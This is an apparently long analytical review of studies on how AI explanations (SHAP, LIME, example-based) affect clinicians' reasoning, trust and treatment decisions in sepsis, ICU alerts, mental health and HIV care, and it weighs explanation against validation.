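The clearest example of considering alternatives involved a man in his seventies with heart failure, whom the researchers called Richard. He was on a ventilator and two vasopressors, and his growing need for oxygen suggested he might have too much fluid in his body. Every AI interface for him mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 physicians who saw one, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six physicians who saw no AI considered them.

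P13 would probably not have thought of diuretics unless Richard's breathing got worse, but found them reasonable after seeing the option. The mention alone may have caused this. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers picked the example after studying many possible patterns. The result is good reason for a larger test but does not establish the size of the effect.

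The list of features that Richard and other patients shared with their neighbours did not visibly influence anyone. This makes sense because a physician who has read the record already knows what makes the patient typical. Ordinary feature explanations resemble this list, so they may do little for experts for the same reason.

Unusual features could have more effect. For another patient, Deborah, the screen flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason for caution with fluids. According to her case description, a recent scan showed no significant valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided the problem had resolved, and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who saw no AI gave her more than a litre.

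Sivaraman and colleagues say this focused attention and enabled a bolder decision. The flag led the physicians to check something relevant, but ruling out valve disease removes only one reason for caution and does not show that Deborah needed more fluid. A doctor who sees a concern on the screen and then dismisses it could end up more reassured than if nobody had mentioned it.

Another physician, P20, was surprised by a risk figure on the screen suggesting that patients did best with neither fluids nor vasopressors. This made P20 think of propofol, a sedative for patients on ventilators that can lower blood pressure and slow the heart. If propofol was causing these effects, the sepsis might already be improving. P20 decided to give some fluid and then stop treatment if the patient kept improving.

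This was a thoughtful response, but the figure may simply reflect that sicker patients were more likely to receive vasopressors. The same problem could make chemotherapy look harmful in the lung cancer records. Suppose that 50 of the 100 neighbours received vasopressors and 15 of them died, while five of the other 50 died. The screen would show a risk of 30% with the drugs and 10% without them, but the gap could come entirely from how ill the patients already were. Comparing patients with similar records reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because the records leave out much of what doctors notice at the bedside.

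Several physicians nevertheless preferred such figures to broad recommendations, and P14 called them "true data". The counts are real and easier to understand than a reinforcement-learning value, but they do not show what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment.

### Is a changed line of thought a better one?

Sivaraman and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on whether people accept AI advice. They would instead judge each piece of information by how it influences reasoning, and they say users value information that moves their thinking towards a decision.

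This approach can explain results that acceptance rates alone cannot. Sivaraman and colleagues compare two earlier studies, one that favoured explanations based on examples and one, the radiography study by Prinster and colleagues, that favoured explanations based on features. In the first study, the examples came in groups and showed whether the AI had been right about them, while the feature explanation gave every feature equal visual weight. In the radiography study, the feature explanation pointed to one region of an X-ray, while the example was a single image. The studies may therefore conflict only because "example" and "feature" are poor descriptions of what people saw.

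However, information can lead a doctor to replace a good plan with a worse one. The 2026 think-aloud study could not show whether second-guessing improved or worsened decisions, because the researchers did not measure decision quality. The record of Richard's real treatment doesn't settle this either. His doctors gave no diuretics at that point, but nobody knows whether they should have.

The group later tested the objection in an experiment with the same model, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). They asked a panel of five experienced intensive-care physicians, who did not see the AI's output, to rate every possible treatment for six complex patients, including Richard and Deborah. They counted a decision as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that patient. They then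 randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice, and each physician also made one decision without advice.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

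No kind of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over working alone, but physicians made significantly better decisions when given a single recommendation than when given options to avoid. The researchers had not expected this, because they thought less direct advice would leave physicians more room to reason for themselves.

The single recommendations were poor, yet physicians who saw them did much better than they would have by always following them. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to physicians adapting the recommendations. They placed the treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor amounts and looked at choices one step away from the recommendation. The share of these neighbouring choices fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it when the advice was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise was not statistically significant on its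 own. When the advice was poor, neighbouring choices were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

The researchers conclude that physicians adapted weak advice selectively, but much of the same pattern could arise if physicians simply tend to move one step towards whatever the AI recommends. When the advice was good, nearly half of the unaided choices were already one step away, so this move would make them match the recommendation. When the advice was poor, more of the unaided choices were further away, and the same move would bring them next to the recommendation. If the best treatment happened to be there, physicians would seem to have adapted the advice selectively without having judged its quality.

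Other results support this more cautious reading. Physicians moved to the exact recommended treatment about as readily when the advice was poor as when it was good. The researchers also added the analysis of neighbouring choices after collecting the data, and it covers only six patients. An experiment could separate the two accounts by giving physicians poor recommendations that differ from the best treatment by different amounts and in different directions.

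The researchers hoped that showing options to avoid would make physicians reconsider risky plans, but this influence on their reasoning can also be harmful. When the AI warned against treatments that were in fact good, the share of physicians who chose them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This could count as second-guessing in the think-aloud study's terms.

Studying how a tool influences clinicians' reasoning is therefore a good way to find out how it works and what to change in it, but it cannot replace measuring whether decisions improve. Expert ratings provide such a measure, although the panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments to settle large disagreements, and for some patients even its best option scored only 5 out of 7. A panel can also judge advice only by what experts currently believe, so if a model discovered a better treatment that the experts had overlooked, the panel would rate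 it as a mistake.

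## How the choice of explanation method affects trust

In the 2023 sepsis study, clinicians rated the AI as more useful when they could see a SHAP chart, but they followed its advice no more often. Trust is the attitude that one can depend on a model, while reliance is acting on its output, and either can occur without the other. A nurse who doubts an alarm may still go to the bedside because checking takes little effort, and a doctor may think highly of a model that has never changed one of her decisions.

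More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, distinguish two kinds of trust, following Jacovi and colleagues. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches what the user expects, while extrinsic trust comes from the model's past performance or from tests. Explanations mostly contribute to intrinsic trust, which is justified only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed.

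Much of the research measures only whether trust increases. Tonekaboni and colleagues wrote in 2019 that explainability was "generally understood to be critical to establishing trust". *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) had two primary objectives, one of which was to increase clinicians' trust. Clinicians rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted a prediction of coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly. This objective can be met even when the prediction is wrong. The other objective was similarity between the explanation and the clinicians' own reasoning. The researchers deducted nothing for variables that the clinicians had not mentioned, so an explanation that listed enough variables would have scored well.

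Studies have also used different questions about trust, and a doctor could reasonably answer each one differently. Among the studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, one asked "Do you trust in AI?", another asked about trust in a single prediction, and a third asked whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in machines.

### Why a sensible explanation may be unfaithful

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) includes a trust scale on which clinicians rate whether the system's explanations faithfully represent its reasoning. Clinicians cannot see the computation, so they can only report an impression, which will depend heavily on whether the explanation makes medical sense.

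A well-known pneumonia model shows why medical sense is a poor guide. The model treated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote the usual account that asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals had treated them aggressively in intensive care.

A faithful explanation for an asthmatic patient would show asthma lowering the risk. Most doctors would find this absurd and trust the model less, and they would be right to if they meant to use the model to decide who could safely go home. If a second explanation method used a crude approximation that left out asthma and listed only age and breathing rate, its explanation would look much better, and doctors would trust the same faulty model more.

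### How two methods can explain one prediction differently

Researchers call it the disagreement problem when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. One of the methods may have described the model badly. But methods can also disagree because they answer different questions, and SHAP is a good example. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. The score for input i is

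φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every possible set of the other inputs, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The score is therefore the change in output from adding input i, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

Imagine a simple alarm that gives 1 if the breathing rate or the heart rate is high, and 0 otherwise. A patient has both. If the breathing rate goes in first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it goes in second, it adds nothing. Its SHAP score is the average, 0.5. Other methods give other answers:

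| Method | Breathing rate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove one input and see what changes | 0 | 0 |
| Find a condition that is enough to set off the alarm | Either one, chosen arbitrarily | Either one, chosen arbitrarily |

Every row describes the alarm correctly. A doctor who saw only the second row might conclude that neither measurement mattered, and a doctor who saw only the third might check the patient's breathing and ignore the heart. Such differences are hard to avoid in a real model with dozens of related measurements.

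### Fourteen clinicians and two sets of reasons

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked Australian intensive-care staff about this problem. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half of the participants had more than 20 years' experience, none had used AI-driven decision support at work, and three still charted observations on paper.

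The model in the study predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. The researchers developed it using records from a Queensland hospital. In the interviews, they showed clinicians a prototype screen for two real patients, with the three main factors behind each alert according to two explanation methods.

For the first patient, Method 1 gave the highest rank to the vital sign that later triggered the warning, while Method 2 did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

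Differences between explanations did not much bother the clinicians. Twelve of the 14 regarded an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. If two different explanations both lead a nurse to check the patient, the difference may not matter. One senior doctor could think of many cases in which different evidence had led to the same conclusion. Six participants put more weight on accurate predictions than on accurate explanations, and one senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor.

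The clinicians cared whether an explanation matched their own thinking. Twelve linked this match to trust, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them. The doctor who did not mind the disagreement also said that a piece of information out of context might be enough to make him less certain.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians tolerate disagreement between explanations as long as the prediction is accurate. That condition matters because the researchers showed only correct alerts, which they chose to test whether a poor explanation would lead clinicians to dismiss a good prediction. On a ward, a doctor doesn't yet know whether an alert is correct and might use the explanation to help decide. The study doesn't show what happens when two methods give different reasons for a false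 alarm and one of those reasons sounds convincing.

Calling Method 1's explanation the more correct one is also a problem. The researchers compared each explanation with the vital sign that triggered the warning, which tests whether the explanation agrees with later events, not whether it is faithful to the model. A model might predict trouble from a rising heart rate hours before a fall in blood pressure sets off the score. An explanation that named heart rate would then be faithful but would fail the comparison.

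*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) set a much stricter standard than these clinicians did. It would call explanations trustworthy only if sufficiently different methods agree on which relationships matter, changing the relevant factors changes the model's output, and the changed output matches what happens to real patients. Until these conditions are met, it advises against using any explanation method to choose a treatment, though it allows that one might help to pick out patients who look deceptively stable. The two positions are compatible because a nurse who only wants to know whom to see first needs less from an explanation than a doctor deciding what to correct.

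### Ten studies with mixed results

Clinicians' tolerance in one set of interviews is weak evidence of how explanations affect trust in general. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) searched for studies up to March 2023 that had measured this effect. They screened 778 articles and kept ten. Five found that explanations increased trust, two found that they could increase or decrease it, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

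The five studies that reported increased trust are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies they reviewed. The largest of the five, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more comprehensible were more inclined to trust them, but physicians who like AI may simply give higher ratings on both questions. In another, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people are not good at identifying the causes of their own attitudes. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

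Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without marked regions to 223 physicians. The markings had no meaningful effect on trust, but physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them. A tool can therefore help physicians without increasing their trust in it, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the benefit.

Two of the ten studies came from Naiseh and colleagues, who compared kinds of explanation directly. In 2021 they interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about cancer prescriptions, using five types:

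| Type | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Local | Reasons for this recommendation |
| Global | The model's general logic |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the recommendation to change |
| Example-based | Similar past cases |
| Confidence | The probability that the recommendation is correct |

The participants liked the idea of explanations but were sceptical about their accuracy. Their trust went wrong in two main ways. Some skipped the explanation because it took too long, seemed redundant or did not interest them. Others misapplied it, by misunderstanding it or by searching it to support a judgement they had already made. The researchers worked with eight more participants to design ways to slow people down, such as making them confirm a decision before it took effect or showing them a recommendation that went against their habits.

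In 2023 the same team studied 41 practitioners, comparing four of these explanation types (all except confidence) with giving no explanation. Participants found example-based and counterfactual explanations easier to understand than the others, but the type made no difference to how technically competent they thought the system was. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The choice of type therefore affected how comfortable participants were with the explanation, but no type appeared to give them better grounds for trust. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because of the mental effort it required.

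### Choices that the user never sees

Developers have usually compared several explanations and discarded most of them before a clinician sees one. In a footnote to their 2023 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues report trying different combinations of classifier and explanation technique for the chart of important measurements. They chose SHAP with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, partly because it gave more "clinically sensible explanations" than the alternatives.

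The model that recommended treatments sorted patients into 750 states. For each state, the team trained a classifier outside the model to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. The chart therefore explained an approximation of how the model sorted patients, but not how the model chose treatments.

The team's choice was understandable, because clinicians can't use a chart they can't read, and methods for explaining reinforcement learning would have required a different kind of model or accurate forecasts of how patients respond. Sivaraman and colleagues also warned readers that the choice of technique can strongly affect the conclusions people draw. But clinicians could not see the discarded versions. If the chart's measurements seemed reasonable, a clinician might take this as a sign that the model's reasoning was sound, even though the team had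 chosen the chart because it seemed reasonable.

Some simple arithmetic shows how selection weakens the evidence. Suppose that an explanation of a good model looks sensible 60% of the time and an explanation of a poor one 30% of the time. A sensible-looking explanation then doubles the odds that the model is good. Now let the developers try four methods, assume that the results are independent, and let them show the most sensible one. The chance that at least one looks sensible is

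1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97% for the good model, and 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% for the poor one.

The same sensible-looking explanation now raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. Real methods are not independent, so the factor would fall by less, but it would still fall. Doctors who don't know about the selection will respond as if the factor were still 2, so their trust will rise even though the model's recommendations have not changed.

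Other teams have made similar choices. In the heartbeat study, the researchers hid LIME scores that did not form a continuous run. Haas and colleagues had two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, check the patient case and its explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. The check was a sensible precaution for interviews about explanation formats, but it makes the participants' later agreement with the SHAP chart much weaker evidence about the model.

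Developers could reduce the problem by first testing each method's faithfulness, then choosing the most readable of those that pass. For the sepsis chart, they could, for example, measure how often the imitation classifiers put a patient in the same state as the clustering program.

### What participants are told about accuracy

Researchers also influence trust by how they introduce a model. The heartbeat team told participants that its model performed well, which was misleading about the abnormal beats that made up most of the test, so participants who accepted wrong predictions were partly trusting the researchers.

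The 2023 sepsis team was more careful about the model's reputation. They called the model "Sepsis-AI" because some clinicians might have known the published arguments about the "AI Clinician". But they told the clinicians that the tool recommended doses that "optimize mortality based on historical data". A clinician could easily take this to mean that the advice saves lives, although nobody had tested the model on patients in a live setting. The team then chose cases in which the advice differed substantially from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. This choice would tend to lower agreement, and the introduction might raise it, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how often clinicians would follow the model in ordinary use.

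Other researchers tell participants less. Anjara and colleagues chose thinking aloud for the lung cancer study because they wanted to avoid priming the oncologists. Kelly and colleagues gave the psychologists in their study no data on how well the model had performed, and one remarked, "I don't know how reliable or valid the model is". Participants without this information can judge the model only by its display, so their trust is mostly a reaction to the display's design. Neither approach reproduces conditions in a hospital, where a doctor may have read a validation report and heard colleagues complain about false alarms.

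The results also depend on whether researchers collect ratings or watch behaviour. In her master's thesis, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (2024), Orłowska asked ten clinicians in Pavia to judge predictions about whether COVID-19 patients should be sent home or admitted to hospital. They rated SHAP as the easiest to understand, the most helpful and the least demanding of three explanation tools. They also accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half of all the predictions were correct. Even if every prediction they rejected was wrong, they still accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

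Behavioural measures of trust also need careful interpretation. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) measured trust as the rate at which users agreed with a chest X-ray model. The model was right 74% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The paper counted trust as fairly calibrated if users agreed less often with wrong predictions than with correct ones. A user who accepted 95% of correct predictions and 94% of wrong ones would meet that criterion. So would a skilled doctor who ignored the model, because her answers would match the model's more often when it was right.

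Researchers need three answers from a doctor to find out what an explanation adds: one without the model, one with the prediction alone, and one with the explanation as well. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* had 20 oncologists assess lung cancer patients first without the model and then with its output and SHAP explanations together. This design can show the combined effect of the output and explanations, but not how much of any change is due to the explanations.

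### How clinicians expect trust to develop

A single session captures a first impression, and doctors who use a model every week will come to know it differently. Four recent studies asked clinicians how their trust would form. They used quite different materials:

| Study | Participants | What they used | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues (2025) | 5 psychologists in Denmark | A working model and four invented patients | Any data on the model's accuracy |
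| Rahman and colleagues (2026) | 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia | A prototype with two real patients | False alarms |
| Wu and colleagues (2026) | 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina | A mock-up with three patients | A running model |
| Haas and colleagues (2026) | 15 heart specialists in Germany | One patient with three explanations | Further cases, including difficult ones |

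The psychologists worked for an online clinic and decided which applicants to invite to an interview. Their model, a small neural network trained on 1,068 past applicants, used questionnaire answers to choose between treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and a specific phobia. To show how uncertain each result was, the program ran each case 100 times, with a random 5% of the network switched off each time, and plotted the spread of the results. The psychologists thought aloud while using the program.

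Kelly and colleagues describe a "trust journey" in four stages. The psychologists first hoped to save time, then tried to make sense of the display, then weighed the risks, and finally decided what they would let the model do. The explanations were clearly useful in the case of a patient with a specific phobia who had low scores on every questionnaire. Several psychologists missed that he had reported a phobia until the screen listed that answer as the main reason for the prediction.

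They trusted the model to send clear cases to an interview but not to reject anyone. They also wanted it to check for suicide risk and to consider what applicants wrote in their own words, which was not part of its input.

The interview guide may have influenced the order of the stages. It started with attitudes to AI, moved to first impressions of the screen and then to confidence and explanations, and ended with a long discussion of trust. The stages may have emerged from free use of the tool, as Kelly and colleagues think, but the same sequence would probably have appeared even if they had not.

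One psychologist said of the model, "I trust it more because I agree with it". Agreement was almost guaranteed in this clinic because the developers had trained the model on treatments chosen by the clinic's own psychologists. A match therefore shows that the model had learned the team's habits. If the team tended to mistake one condition for another, the model would probably do the same, and the psychologists would find its agreement reassuring.

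Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, also combined interviews with thinking aloud. Their participants included physicians, pharmacists, nurses and social workers. The mock-up showed the risk that a patient's HIV treatment would stop working, with LIME scores for the features behind it. The researchers told participants that the three risk levels were fixed illustrations. Participants still rated "This system is trustworthy" 3.88 out of 5 on average, which can't reflect the accuracy of the predictions because the mock-up made none.

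The interviews revealed more than the ratings. Physicians and nurse practitioners, who prescribe the drugs, tended to be more sceptical than support staff. One participant, "inherently distrustful of AI", would consider adopting it after using it alongside normal practice for a time. Another would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own estimate. Several looked first for the viral load and the CD4 count (a measure of immune health), and doubted that a model could do well without data on whether a patient had a home.

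Across the four studies, clinicians said they would come to trust a model by using it and seeing it perform well. Eleven of the 14 Australians mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or reflection on outcomes, and five of the German participants called trust a long process that explanations can support but not replace. Clinicians in all four groups also judged a model by whether it agreed with them, and many wanted the explanation mainly when it disagreed. This is efficient, but a doctor who makes the same mistake as the model is unlikely to open the explanation.

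Rahman and colleagues argue that explanations matter most at the start and less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once. None of the four studies followed anyone over weeks or months of use, so they record only how clinicians expect to behave.

Using a model is also a less reliable way to judge its accuracy than the participants assumed. If a model is wrong in one case out of ten, a doctor has about a 35% chance of seeing no errors in the first ten cases. She also has to find out when it was wrong. An intensive-care nurse will know within hours whether a patient got worse, while an HIV physician may wait months. Even then, a doctor who acts on an alert and sees the patient stay well can't tell whether she prevented a crisis or responded to a false alarm.

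### Explanation or validation

Formal testing is the obvious alternative if neither a sensible-looking explanation nor a few weeks of use is a sound basis for trust. This position is associated with Ghassemi and colleagues, who in 2021 called explanations of individual decisions unreliable or superficial. Sivaraman and colleagues cite the same work for the strategy of teaching users a model's overall strengths and weaknesses, as found by external validation (testing the model on patients from outside the original data).

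Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on the wider dispute over whether clinical models need explanations or whether validation is enough, and found no consensus and no trend over time. Supporters of validation often point out that doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without fully knowing how they work, because trials show they are effective. The philosopher Alex London argues that results from rigorous testing are often more dependable than theories about mechanisms. On this view, doctors should expect the same testing of a model, and a wrong explanation adds another way for the system to fail.

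One weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a drug that works in one city will usually work in the next, but a model may not. One paper in the review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development and then struggled in Thailand, where poor lighting left many images ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a fault in the training data, which doctors can discover from an honest account of how the developers built and tested the model. They are right that an explanation of each image would not have fixed the lighting. But their answer also means that one good validation study is not enough, because each hospital needs evidence from conditions like its own. An Australian doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study asked for a demonstration in the type of hospital where he worked.

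Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring models to be explainable can't improve performance, because the best model in a restricted set can't beat the best in the full set. This is true of the best possible models, but developers have to find a model with limited data, and a simpler one may perform better in practice. The argument doesn't apply to explanations that use SHAP, LIME or past cases. Developers add these to a finished model without changing its predictions, so the case against them has to be that they mislead people.

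A harder objection to relying on validation is that it measures average performance, while the doctor is treating one patient. When a model contradicts her, she can't tell from its overall accuracy which of them is wrong in this case. Defenders of explanation say that knowing the model's reasons would let her settle the disagreement. Anjara and colleagues defend local explanations more modestly, as simple and intuitive support for a prediction.

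Simplicity helps a busy doctor, but it does not make an explanation reliable, and some of the oncologists in their own study still misunderstood where the score came from. The experiments on wrong advice give little reason to think that explanations usually help doctors tell who is right in a disagreement.

Validation can also be more specific than a single average. The heartbeat model, for example, has separate results for rare beats. For a patient who fits none of the tested groups, neither validation nor explanations help much, and the doctor has to rely on her own examination.

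Explanations are easier to defend as a tool for developers, who can look for patterns across thousands of cases without having to trust any single explanation. A developer who noticed that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective could investigate before doctors used it. The explanation alone would not show whether the model was faulty, because that depends on what the hospital wants to use it for. London points out that the model may have been right about asthmatic patients who receive the usual intensive care, and wrong only about what would happen without that care.
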